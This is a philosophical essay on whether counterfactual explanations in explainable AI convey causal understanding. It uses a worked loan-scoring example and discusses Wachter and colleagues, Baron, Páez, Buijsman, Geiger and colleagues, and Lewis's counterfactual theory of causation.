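# Causal understanding and counterfactual explanations in explainable AI

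## Counterfactual explanations and the causes they might reveal

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that seeks to give people reasons for the outputs of machine learning models. These models are trained on past data to turn a set of input variables, called features, into an output such as a score or a label. A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the model to give another specified output. A typical example is "With 6,000 more income, the bank would have approved the loan." Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a person who hears this learns what caused the refusal.

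### Opaque models

A model is opaque when people cannot tell why it returns the outputs it does. In 2016 Jenna Burrell described three causes of opacity, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) takes up in discussing medical AI: the owner may conceal the model on purpose, the user may lack the technical training to follow it, or the mathematics may involve so many dimensions that it does not match how people reason. The third problem remains even for an expert with full access. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) uses a coarser division by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, between models too complex for anyone to understand and models that are merely proprietary. It places a program that courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending in the second group. Publishing such a program might make it readable, but publishing the ten million weights of a deep neural network would help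 very little. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out that even a network's designers, who have full access to the learning process, may not understand how it learned.

People still want reasons for a model's output. In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, the philosopher Baron (2023) treats these reasons as something institutions owe the people affected. If a bank or a court uses a model's output to make a decision with serious consequences for someone, that person should be able to understand why the model gave it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) mentions a practical worry, that users of an opaque system may fail to notice bias or spurious reasoning in it.

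### The proposal of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell

Most earlier work tried to meet this demand by describing the model's internal logic, or by building a simpler model that imitates it near the case in question. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggested explaining decisions without describing the model's internals. They set three aims for an explanation, from the point of view of the person affected: it should help her understand why the decision was made, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what could change to get her a better result from the same model in future.

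Wachter and colleagues' explanations all have the same form. The model returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on; had those variables taken the values *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, with every other variable unchanged, the model would have returned *p*′. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and would have granted it at £45,000. The bank can give this explanation without publishing its formula, and the applicant needs no mathematics to use it. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge a forerunner in machine learning. David Martens and Foster Provost had explained why a classifier labelled a web page as adult by finding words whose removal would change the label. That method could only remove words and did not extend to quantities like income.

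The proposal draws on the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers, Robert Nozick among them, hold that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this to "If q were false, S would not believe p", and they count *q* as an explanation of S's belief. If someone trusts a colleague because the colleague is a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust, since the trust would disappear without it, even though star signs have nothing to do with who deserves trust. In a counterfactual explanation, the model takes the place of S and its output takes the place of the belief.

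According to this passage, changing *q* would cause the belief to change, but one does not need to know of any causal relationship between *q* and *p*, that is, between the star sign and actual trustworthiness. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) objects that the proposal moves straight from Nozick's condition to a definition of explanation, without arguing that a condition on knowledge should supply one. This is a fair complaint about the text, but it leaves open whether the definition is good on other grounds.

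### A refused loan

A small invented model makes it possible to check such claims by hand. A bank scores loan applications with the formula

score = income + savings − 0.2 × debt + 10 × postcode group

where the three sums of money are in thousands and the postcode group is either 0 or 1. The bank approves any application that scores 50 or more. One applicant has an income of 40, savings of 10, a debt of 30 and an address in postcode group 0. Her score is 40 + 10 − 6 + 0 = 44, and the bank refuses her.

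She is 6 points short. Four changes to a single feature would each have been enough:

| Feature changed | Actual value | Value needed | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 46 | 50 |
| Savings | 10 | 16 | 50 |
| Debt | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Postcode group | 0 | 1 | 54 |

There are also endless combinations, such as 3 more income and 3 more savings. Each row gives a true counterfactual explanation, but she can use them in very different ways. The income row gives her a target for next year. To follow the debt row, she would have to clear everything she owes. The postcode row is poor advice for most people, but it may be what she needs to contest the decision, for instance if the two groups of postcodes differ in ethnic composition.

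The formula fits on one line, so the model is opaque to the applicant only because the bank keeps it secret. Nobody could draw up the table for a real neural network by inspecting it, so a computer has to search for the changes.

### Searching for the closest change

Wachter and colleagues state the search as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

$$\min_{z} \max_{\lambda} \; \big[\, d(x, z) + \lambda\,(f(z) - t)^2 \,\big]$$

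Here $x$ is the applicant's actual input, $z$ is a candidate for the altered one, and $t$ is the score she wants. The trained model $f$ has fixed weights, and $f(z)$ is the score it would give the altered input. The squared term measures how far the candidate misses the target, and $d(x, z)$ measures how far it lies from her actual data. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily a miss counts. The program finds the best $z$ for one value of $\lambda$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the output is close enough to $t$. This search is meant to return the nearest input that reaches the target, but it can get stuck in a poor solution, so the program runs it from several random starting points. The different end points can serve as alternative explanations.

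As written, the squared term also penalises scores above the target. For a bank that approves every score of 50 or more, it makes sense to penalise only shortfalls, as in the calculations below.

Nearly everything now depends on what "near" means. The rule that only the smallest input changes that alter the output go into the explanation is the proximity constraint, and it needs a measure of size that can compare a change in debt with a change in address. Their suggestion is

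$$d(x, z) = \sum_{k \in F} \frac{|z_k - x_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $F$ is the set of features, $x_k$ is the applicant's value for feature $k$, and $z_k$ is the altered value. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of the feature. To get it for income, take the median income in a reference set of people, work out how far each person's income lies from that median, and take the median of those distances. Dividing by it makes a change count for less in a feature that varies a lot from person to person.

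Suppose the deviations among the bank's customers are 12 for income, 3 for savings and 20 for debt. Then raising income by 6 is a distance of 6/12 = 0.5, raising savings by 6 is a distance of 2, and clearing the debt is a distance of 1.5. The search returns the income change because it has the smallest distance. With other customers, it might have returned the savings change for the same model and applicant.

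If more than half the customers live in one postcode group, the median absolute deviation for postcode group is zero and the formula divides by zero, so somebody at the bank has to choose a scale. In this example, the change of postcode is the closest of the four if the scale is above 2, but farther than the change of income if the scale is below 2. With no scaling at all, the change of postcode would be the closest by a wide margin, since going from 0 to 1 is a change of only 1.

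Summing absolute differences rather than squared ones also tends to produce explanations that change few features. If the search minimised unscaled squared distance with the postcode fixed, the applicant would have to raise her income by about 2.9, raise her savings by about 2.9 and cut her debt by about 0.6. This explanation is correct, but harder to remember than "earn 6 more".

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network with 941 weights. They trained it to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam, using data known to produce bias against Black students. For five students, they asked what changes would give an average predicted grade. Unscaled squared distance produced nonsensical results, including values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race,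 which could only be 0 or 1. When they forced race to a permitted value, the search returned grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The scaled absolute distance changed no grade-point averages. It changed only the LSAT score for the three white students, but for both Black students it also changed their race to white.

They conclude that, with distances of this kind, a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because the search returns only some of the dependencies. Likewise, the loan applicant who is told only about income cannot infer that her postcode was irrelevant.

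A counterfactual explanation should describe an input that could actually occur, but searching for the nearest input that changes a model's output does not guarantee this. When applied to image classifiers, the same kind of search finds adversarial perturbations, which are changes to a picture that a person can barely see but that make the classifier assign it to a different class. Wachter and colleagues describe these as counterfactuals under another name and suspect that the altered pictures lie just outside the space of real images.

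### Observing and intervening

The search for a counterfactual explanation changes one input and holds the others fixed. In reality, changing one thing usually changes others too, and the theory of causation describes this difference precisely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm. A low reading is therefore a reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand has no effect on the weather. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which means that it sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, so that the variable's usual causes no longer determine it. A reading set this way no longer helps predict a storm.

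A structural causal model lets us calculate the effects of an intervention. It is a set of equations, each giving one variable in terms of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a gas grill in which the flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and how well the meat is cooked equals the flame times whether there is meat on the grill (1 if so, 0 if not). With the gas at 3, the igniter pressed and meat on the grill, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. To represent an intervention that sets the flame to 1, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = 1". The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3, because intervening on a variable can change what it causes but not what normally causes it.

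Equations can also describe the applicant's finances. Suppose that people in her town save a quarter of a year's income, so that savings = 0.25 × income, which fits her income of 40 and savings of 10. Let debt be 30 and the postcode group 0 for everyone. If the bank *observes* that a customer has savings of 16, it can infer an income of 64 and a score of 64 + 16 − 6 = 74. If an aunt *gives* the applicant 6, her savings rise to 16 but her income remains 40, so she scores 40 + 16 − 6 = 50. The 24-point difference comes from income, because high savings are evidence of a high income but do not cause it.

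*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) sets out the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers observational questions, usually written P(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* among cases where one sees *x*. Doing covers interventional questions, usually written P(*y* | do(*x*)), the probability of *y* when one sets *x*. Imagining, the top level, covers what would have happened in a case whose actual course is already known. A counterfactual explanation belongs to this level because it concerns a particular applicant and a particular refusal. For a fixed formula with no element of chance, the question is unusually easy to answer, because one can change the entry and run the formula again, whereas nobody can rerun a person's life.

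### Three questions about one refusal

"What caused the refusal?" can therefore mean several things, and the answers do not have to agree.

It can mean "Which features caused this output?" The relevant intervention is then on the entries in the application. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) formalizes this by using separate variables for a person's true features and the values entered into the algorithm. Typing 46 in the income box leaves the savings box at 10, whatever people in the town do with their money, and the score is 50. A feature or internal state on which the output depends is a *cause in the model*. On the interventionist account of Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while the other variables stay fixed. Income looks like a cause in the model on this account.

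It can also mean asking what causes what in the applicant's life. If her pay really rose to 46, then by the savings equation her savings would rise to 11.5 and her score to 51.5. She would need only 44.8, because her savings would then rise to 11.2 and make up the rest. Her pay is a *cause in the world* of her savings, meaning a real condition that brings about another. The bank's formula does not include this link, but it matters for recourse, meaning what she can do to obtain a better decision. Conversely, the formula adds 10 points for a postcode whether or not living there makes anybody more likely to repay.

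Finally, someone may be asking what happens inside the model between input and output. The loan formula does a few additions and a subtraction. A neural network has layers of internal states, and researchers can intervene on those too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines a counterfactual output as the one the network would have produced if an internal component had taken another value and all external factors had stayed the same. These internal states also help cause the output, but a statement about income and savings gives no information about them.

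Wachter and colleagues chose not to use a causal model of the applicant's circumstances. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. For one important use, such models may also be unnecessary. An applicant checking her file for mistakes wants to know what would follow if the bank had entered her income wrongly, and correcting a typing error in one field does not change the others. Much subsequent work makes the same simplification. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) describes its standard definition as non-causal and assigns methods that use structural causal models to a separate branch of research.

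"Non-causal" in that sense means only that the method does not model how the features affect one another. A reader could easily take it to mean that the explanation identifies no causes at all, and some of the criticism encourages this reading. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) argues that counterfactual explanations rest on correlations between inputs and predictions in the training data, which may not match the causal structure of reality. Such a mismatch would be a serious problem for an applicant planning her finances, but whether the income entry caused her score of 44 is a separate question. Baron is concerned only with the model, and defines causal understanding as true belief about which input variables caused the model to give one output rather than a specified alternative. The understanding is partial if a person correctly identifies some of the causes, and full if she identifies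 all of them without mistaking anything else for a cause.

Researchers disagree about two questions. The first is whether explaining an output requires causal understanding, or whether it is enough that the applicant can challenge the decision and knows what to do next. The second is whether counterfactual explanations provide causal understanding, and if so how much. If causal understanding is required and counterfactuals don't provide it, then the bank that reports "6,000 more income" has not explained its refusal, even if the applicant finds the figure useful.

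## The argument that explanation requires true beliefs about causes

A definition of causal understanding does not show that anyone needs it. Baron has an argument that people do, and it runs in four steps:

1. Explainable AI aims to give people an understanding of why a model returned the output it did.
2. A person understands why *p* only if, for some *q*, she believes that *q* caused *p* and her belief is true.
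3. Someone facing an opaque model cannot form such a belief unless she receives accurate information about what caused the output.
4. So explainable AI must give people accurate information about what caused the output.

He calls step 2 "Understanding Why" and says that philosophers generally accept it. It requires only one true belief about one cause. The loan applicant with a score of 44 meets it if she correctly believes that her income entry caused the refusal, even if she never hears about savings, debt or postcode. A false belief does not count, however sensible it sounds. The condition is necessary but may not be sufficient, and philosophers disagree about what else understanding requires, such as a story linking the cause to the effect.

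The ideas in this argument are older. In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed work on explanation in philosophy and psychology for AI researchers, and Baron credits him with the idea that counterfactual explanations matter because they carry information about causes. In the same year Andreas Holzinger and colleagues, writing about medical AI, introduced the word "causability" for how far an explanation gives a human expert causal understanding. They modelled the term on "usability" and, like usability, it covers effectiveness, efficiency and the user's satisfaction.

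Yu-Liang Chou and colleagues discussed causability in a 2022 systematic review of counterfactual methods. They held that explainable AI must provide causal understanding, but they found very little research connecting the two and concluded that nobody had shown whether counterfactual methods provide such understanding. Some researchers had borrowed the mathematics of structural causal models, but in their view nobody had used Pearl and Woodward's account of what a cause is to check the explanations. Baron adds the philosophical reason for requiring causal understanding, which is step 2, and drops satisfaction from the requirement.

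### Feeling that one understands

Suppose the bank had told the applicant that it refused her because of current market conditions. The reason sounds familiar and she might accept it, even though the formula has no term for market conditions. She would then have what Baron calls perceived understanding, the experience of seeming to understand. Genuine understanding consists of true beliefs about causes and the ability to draw correct inferences from them, including about similar cases.

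One can test for the difference by asking her whether a neighbour with an income of 47 and otherwise identical finances would get the loan. If she knows that an extra 6 in income would have been enough, she can answer yes. The remark about market conditions gives her no basis for an answer.

Baron notes that an explanation can also be compelling because it presents a clear plan of action. This is a concern for counterfactual explanations, since "earn 6,000 more" is a plan of action. A reader's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the explanation worked, and experiments have since measured how much people's sense of understanding differs from their actual understanding. Baron claims only that explainable AI aims at genuine understanding *at least sometimes*, so his conclusion covers only those cases.

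### Why contesting a decision takes more

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell also wanted explanations to give people grounds to contest decisions. One way to contest a decision is to show that a feature such as race or age helped cause it and should not have. Baron argues that knowing one true cause is not enough for this, since an applicant who hears only about her income cannot rule out her postcode as another cause. Challenging a bank is costly, so she needs a list of causes that is guaranteed to be complete to know whether a challenge is worthwhile.

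This seems too strong if she decides to contest the bank's decision, but right if she decides not to. If the bank's letter names the postcode, she can contest the decision without knowing anything about the role of debt. She needs the full list to conclude safely that there is nothing to contest. A regulator would also need it to clear the bank of discrimination.

### Tested reliability instead of explanation

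Some philosophers reject step 1. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) counts Alex John London among those who think that explanation methods are unnecessary and that people should judge models by their reliability. London's examples come from medicine. Doctors had good reason to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because it did work. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that words like "interpretability" have no settled meaning, and that people can pursue its goals, such as detecting discrimination, by other means.

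In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) answers the complaint about terminology by defining all the terms through understanding. On his account, a model is interpretable to someone if that person can understand it well enough. This makes the terminology more consistent, but it doesn't show that anyone needs interpretability.

The defenders of reliability are right about prediction. Even Oh and Jin (2026), who criticize overconfident explanation in science in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, accept that a good track record can justify believing a model's output without explaining why it is correct. They object only when scientists go on to infer how the phenomenon itself works, since a model can match the outcomes through a different mechanism.

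But a track record describes many cases, and the applicant is asking about one. Páez makes this point in *Axe the X in XAI* with a classifier that recognises cats. If someone asks how it reached a particular answer, replying that it is usually right about cats doesn't help. Likewise, if the bank's model is right about 95 applicants in every 100, the applicant still doesn't know whether she is one of the other five. The postcode may also be part of what makes the model accurate, in which case a test of accuracy would count in favour of the feature she has most reason to contest.

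London's argument is strong for a doctor deciding whether to use a tool, but weak for a person who wants to dispute the tool's decision about her. Krishnan's alternative works better in the second case, because an auditor can compare a model's decisions for two groups without explaining any one of them, although the person would still not know why she was refused.

### Explanations that are partly false

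Step 2 requires a true belief, but philosophers agree on this less than "philosophers generally accept" suggests. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) describes a range of positions. The strictest is that only true explanations give understanding. A middle position allows some of the information to be false, and the most permissive is that even distorted or false accounts can give understanding. The survey finds no consensus on which view suits AI.

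The issue is pressing because many explanation methods simplify the model they explain. The widely used LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the opaque model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. It then reports which features carry the most weight in that sum. Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong", since a simplified model that always agreed with the opaque one could replace it. Fleisher gives the name "rationalization objection" to the related complaint that a second model computing something different cannot reveal why the first gave its output, and only leaves people with the impression that they understand.

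His answer is that science is full of useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted. They do, but the law still explains why a balloon swells as it rises. Sullivan compares it with a model that the Dutch health institute used in 2021 to trace nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. The institute later removed this simplification because it shifted blame from motorways to farms.

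The ideal gas law and the Dutch nitrogen model both contain deliberate falsehoods, so falsehood alone cannot explain what went wrong in the Dutch case. Sullivan borrows a criterion from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result. The ideal gas law meets this criterion at low pressure and high temperature, because the particle interactions it ignores hardly affect how pressure, volume and temperature relate. The Dutch model fails it because it distorts the distance that road nitrogen travels, which greatly affects who is responsible for the nitrogen.

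The same criterion distinguishes between two simplified accounts of the loan formula. One is the rule "the bank refuses anyone with an income below 46". This is false as a general rule, because a customer in postcode group 0 with an income of 30, savings of 30 and no debt scores 60. But it gives the applicant a true belief about her own case, that her income entry made the difference and 46 would have been enough. The other account is the original formula without the postcode term. It gives the correct score for every customer in postcode group 0, including her. But anyone who takes it for the whole formula will conclude that her address made no difference, when an address in group 1 would have given her a score of 54. The second account is therefore worse for her if she wants to contest the decision, even though it is far more accurate than the first.

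Defenders of idealisation therefore allow less falsehood than it first appears. Fleisher defines an explanation as information about causal patterns, which a person grasps when she accepts it and can use it. Under Strevens's criterion, idealisations may not misrepresent the factors that make a difference. An explanation can be false in many places and still satisfy step 2, which requires only that the resulting belief about some cause be true. Existing methods may still fall short, since Sullivan judges that leading counterfactual and feature-importance methods are prone to failed idealisation.

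### Putting understanding or communication first

Páez thinks the argument is wrong to start with explanation. He had already claimed in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) that what AI researchers call explanations have too little in common with scientific explanations for theories of scientific explanation to help. In his later chapter, he proposes dropping the word "explanation" and asking directly whether people understand. He holds that people understand a system to the extent that they can use it successfully, which includes predicting what it would do in other circumstances, repairing it, improving it, and even gaming it.

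Páez disputes the idea that causes are what matters, citing an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A student who has memorised that carbon dioxide causes global warming can answer the exam question, but she does not understand why the planet is warming until she grasps how carbon dioxide warms it. Páez makes the same complaint about counterfactual explanations, from which people learn how to change an output but not why it changes.

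The example shows that knowing a cause is not *sufficient* for understanding, but Baron never claimed it was. A student who blamed the warming on sunspots would be further from understanding than the one with the memorised answer. Páez does have an argument about whether true beliefs are necessary. He points out that the ability to answer what-if questions rests on a theory or causal model, and that nobody can confirm such a theory absolutely, so truth is too strict a requirement. This difficulty is serious in science but much less serious for a fixed program, because one can enter 46 and check the output.

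Páez proposes giving people simple substitute models, such as short lists of if-then rules for estimating a patient's risk of stroke. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) had compared such models to a do-it-yourself kit that practitioners can use to answer their own what-if questions, but they doubted that handing over a kit is the easiest way to explain something. Páez wants the substitute to be "causal enough" for its user to see how the parts depend on one another, and how much is enough depends on the context. His proposal therefore keeps step 2 in a considerably relaxed form.

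Another way to loosen the argument starts from conversation. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, treat an explanation as something a speaker tells a listener who has asked why. They keep causation in the meaning of the word "because": "*p* because *q*" is true only if *q* was an actual cause of *p*. What makes one true answer better than another is how much it helps the listener. In slightly simplified notation, the goodness of a message $m$ is

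$$\text{Goodness}(m) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid m)\,R(a) \;-\; \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,R(a)$$

Here $R(a)$ is how well action $a$ would turn out for the listener, $\pi(a \mid m)$ is the probability that he takes it after hearing the message, and $\pi_0(a)$ is the probability that he takes it without an explanation. A message that leaves him worse off has negative goodness.

In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, who lives nearby in a thatched house, asks why. He considers four possibilities equally likely: that such fires depend on the thatch alone, on the drought alone, on both together, or on either one. The chance that thatch matters is therefore three in four. The answer "because the roof was thatched" rules out the drought-only possibility, so he can be sure that thatch matters. "Because of the drought" rules out the thatch-only possibility, and if he takes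 the words at face value, the chance that thatch matters falls to two in three. Both answers may be true, but only the first gives him more reason to replace his roof.

Step 2 does not settle which of the four features the applicant needs to know about. A true belief about any of them satisfies the principle equally well, but which one helps her depends on whether she wants to reapply or contest the decision.

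It also gives some reason to doubt step 3, because listeners infer more than they are told. When a tanned friend explains that she has just been in Rome, we infer that it was sunny there. But someone facing an opaque model has much less background knowledge to draw on. Harding and colleagues also assume for simplicity that the speaker knows all the facts and wants only to help. A listener who trusts such a speaker can learn from what she leaves out. If the applicant trusts a bank that wants to avoid a lawsuit in the same way, she will infer from its silence about postcodes that they played no part.

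### Buijsman's objection that trained models have no causes

So far nobody has disputed the word "caused" in step 2, but the principle is too broad as a claim about all understanding. A mother cannot share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, because 3 does not divide 23. One can understand this without believing that anything caused it. Baron writes that mathematical objects are the wrong kind of thing to stand in causal relations, so presumably he means the principle to cover only things that have causes.

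In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) argues that trained models are not among them. This revises his earlier approach, which used Woodward's causal framework to analyse explanations of AI, and he gives two reasons for the change.

First, machine learning is mathematical from start to finish. A textbook begins with pairs of inputs and outputs and describes a procedure for fitting a function to them, and there are theorems about which functions a neural network can approximate. People who ask for an explanation want to know how that function behaves, not about the electrical processes that happen to compute it.

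On its own this does not prove much. Astronomers also describe a planet's orbit with a function, but nobody concludes from this that the planet moves without a cause. Buijsman could reply that a planet exists whether or not anyone writes down the function, whereas a trained model is created by fitting the function. That reply depends on what sort of thing a program is, which is the subject of his second argument.

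A trained model is software, and the same software can run on many machines. It can also run wrongly, because of a bug in the code or a fault in the hardware, so there must be a standard that the physical run fails to meet. Several philosophers have concluded that a program is an abstract artefact, a specification that people create for a purpose and that machines carry out. Buijsman agrees. Each run on a particular computer is a chain of causes and effects, but he thinks explainable AI sets out to explain the specification, which is not. Páez reaches a similar view, regarding causal talk about neural networks as an analogy because their nodes pass numbers to each other rather than physical quantities.

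Buijsman allows that outputs can be explained, since they still depend on inputs. He adopts an account of mathematical counterfactuals that Baron developed with Mark Colyvan and David Ripley. On this account, "If A were so, B would be so" is true when some situation in which A and B both hold is closer to the actual one than any in which A holds and B does not. The account includes impossible situations because the antecedent may itself be impossible, as in "if 13 were not prime". The applicant's counterfactual does not require an impossible situation, since the formula already fixes a score for an income of 46.

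He then restates Woodward's conditions for an intervention without the word "cause". An intervention must set a variable from outside, affect the output only through that variable, and be unconnected with anything else that influences the output. Changes to a model's inputs can meet all these conditions, so researchers can still use structural causal models, with the arrows standing for dependence.

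### Which way the explanation runs

Without causation, it is difficult to say why explanation runs in only one direction. The income entry explains the score, but not the other way around. An equation relating the two can be read either way, so it lacks the direction that a causal relation has.

One proposed solution is that only the forward counterfactual has a definite answer. If the income entry had been 46, the score would have been 50, but any of endlessly many inputs might have produced a score of 50. The philosopher Marc Lange objects that the vagueness disappears once one fills in enough detail, and Buijsman points out that counterfactual search methods supply this detail by fixing a distance measure. With the deviations used earlier and a scale below 2 for postcode, the statement "had the score been 50, the income entry would have been 46" is true.

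Buijsman's own solution relies on the order of execution. A program specifies which step comes first, and a value in the first line cannot depend on a value in the last. If someone alters the score while the program is running, the income entry does not change. Buijsman allows that this order may depend on the causal order of the machines that run the program.

That is a large concession for someone who denies that the model has causes, and Buijsman accepts that it will not work everywhere. Three common statistical definitions of fairness require a model to approve the same share of each group, the same share of each group's members who would repay, and the same share of those who would not. If half of one group and 30 per cent of another would repay, and the model approves 80 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of the rest in both groups, it approves 50 per cent of the first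 group and 38 per cent of the second, which fails the first definition. Except in special cases, such as groups that repay at the same rate, no useful model can satisfy all three. This explains why auditors keep finding the trade-off, without referring to a program or an order of steps. Buijsman concludes that explanations in AI get their direction from more than one source.

### The case for calling computation causal

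Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take the opposite view, that explanations of computation are causal explanations. Programmers who are debugging ask what made a variable take the wrong value. Alan Turing described his machine in terms of states that bring about other states.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small circuit with four inputs. One gate checks whether the first two inputs match, another checks whether the last two match, and a third checks whether the first two gates give the same output. One can force the second gate to output "match" whatever its inputs are, and see what the circuit returns. Geiger and colleagues consider the ability to intervene in this way enough to make the circuit a structural causal model, with gates in place of equations.

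A neural network can implement the same circuit. In a small network that they build by hand, one internal unit holds the amount by which the first input exceeds the second, or zero if it doesn't, and its partner holds the reverse. The two units are equal exactly when the inputs match, so together they play the part of the first gate. The general requirement is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

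where $L$ is the network, $H$ is the circuit, $i$ is an intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the circuit. The map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the circuit. In words, if one intervenes on the network and translates the result, one gets what the circuit would have given under the matching intervention.

This does not fully refute Buijsman, because Geiger and colleagues do not really argue that computation is causal. They adopt that view from earlier philosophers and note that others deny it. Their causal models are themselves mathematical objects, and they describe implementation as a relation between two abstract objects. Buijsman could therefore accept all their equations and replace "causes" with "depends on".

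They do distinguish a mathematical function from a computational model, which counts against Buijsman's first argument. A function, they say, only records which outputs go with which inputs. One program might add the applicant's income to her savings before subtracting a fifth of her debt, and another might subtract first. Both compute the same function, but through different intermediate values, so a programmer could intervene on a value in the first program that never occurs in the second. A person who wants to know how the model reached its output is asking about more than the function. The distinction does not count against Buijsman's second argument, because a specification can include the steps.

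That second argument has a different weakness. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her, and that refusal was a particular event, caused by the number a particular computer returned that day. Suppose she had entered 46 and a faulty memory chip had changed it to 40. According to the specification, her score is 50 and she gets the loan. An account of the abstract model would explain an approval that never happened, and only the causal history of the run explains the refusal. Buijsman recognizes that the abstract model and the machine agree only when nothing malfunctions, and he treats this as a reason to distinguish them. It is equally a reason to think that people who contest decisions are asking about the machine.

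Even if computation is causal, it remains open which causal description of a network is right. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, a network that performs a task implements *every* algorithm for it if one allows arbitrarily complicated translations between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues accept this as a consequence of their definition, and add that a good explanation must also help predict what the network will do with new inputs. The difficulty concerns internal states and does not affect statements about income and savings, where everyone agrees on what the variables are.

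### What would change if Buijsman were right

Very little would change in practice. A programmer would still test whether income mattered by changing the entry and running the program again, which Buijsman recommends as the easiest way to evaluate such a counterfactual. Baron's argument would need only small changes. Step 2 would require a true belief that *p* depended on *q*, and the conclusion would be that explainable AI must give people accurate information about what the output depended on. Perceived understanding would be no better than before, and the applicant would still need a full list before she could rule out a challenge.

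The larger effect would be on critics of counterfactual explanations. They often object that these explanations show only how sensitive a model is to its inputs, and not what caused its output. If trained models have no causes in the strict sense, there is no cause in the model for the explanation to leave out. On the interventionist account, an input to which the output is sensitive is a cause, so the explanation already identifies one. On either view, critics need to restate the objection. They could mean that the explanation leaves out other features on which the output depends, offers no general rule, or does not cover causes in the world. Each of these may be a real fault, but none depends on whether software is abstract.

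### How far philosophical argument can go

Arguments like these rely on our judgements about cases, such as whether the student with the memorised answer understands global warming, or whether the applicant who blames market conditions understands why she was refused. It seems clear that the applicant does not, which is enough to show that a satisfying explanation can fail. People disagree more about the student, and Baron and Páez may partly be disagreeing about which of two useful achievements to call "understanding". A bank or a regulator can avoid that dispute by specifying which one it wants.

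This method cannot show whether the model's output really depends on the features a search program returns, or what people come to believe when they read the result. The first requires analyzing the search and checking the features against the model. The second requires experiments, for example to measure how many readers would wrongly take "6,000 more income" for the full list of causes.

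## Whether the features a counterfactual names are causes

If the applicant's income entry had been 46 instead of 40, the bank would have approved her loan. Whether this makes her income a *cause* of the refusal is a further question. The philosopher David Lewis based his theory of causation on counterfactuals like this one and came close to saying that they are enough to establish a cause, but he still had to add conditions.

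### Dependence without causation

Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, took up David Hume's remark that without the cause the effect "never had existed". By Lewis's definition, an actual event *e* depends causally on another actual event *c* if *e* would not have occurred without *c*, and such dependence is enough to make *c* a cause. To work out what would have happened without *c*, he considers the possible worlds (complete ways things might have gone) that are most similar to ours but in which *c* does not occur.

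Some counterfactual dependence isn't causal. A diamond would not be hard if its molecules did not form a tight lattice, but Baron notes that the lattice does not cause the hardness, because the hardness consists in it. Nobody can write "party" without writing an "a", but writing the "a" doesn't seem to cause anyone to write "party". In Lewis's example, the planets would have obeyed different laws of motion if the gravitational constant had been different, but we would not call one law the cause of the other.

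Lewis excluded such cases by requiring that *c* and *e* be distinct events. In a later postscript, he explained that distinct events have nothing in common, so neither is part of the other. Writing an "a" is part of writing "party", and laws of nature are not events.

His other condition is that the counterfactual must not involve "backtracking", Lewis's term for inferring a different past from the supposed change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis keeps the past as it was until about the time of the change, then allows a "miracle", a small local violation of the laws of nature, to bring the change about. If a barometer had read high before a storm instead of low, the miracle would have moved the needle but left the air pressure low, so the storm would still have come. Backtracking would infer from the high reading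 that the pressure had been high and there would have been no storm, which would make the reading a cause of the storm.

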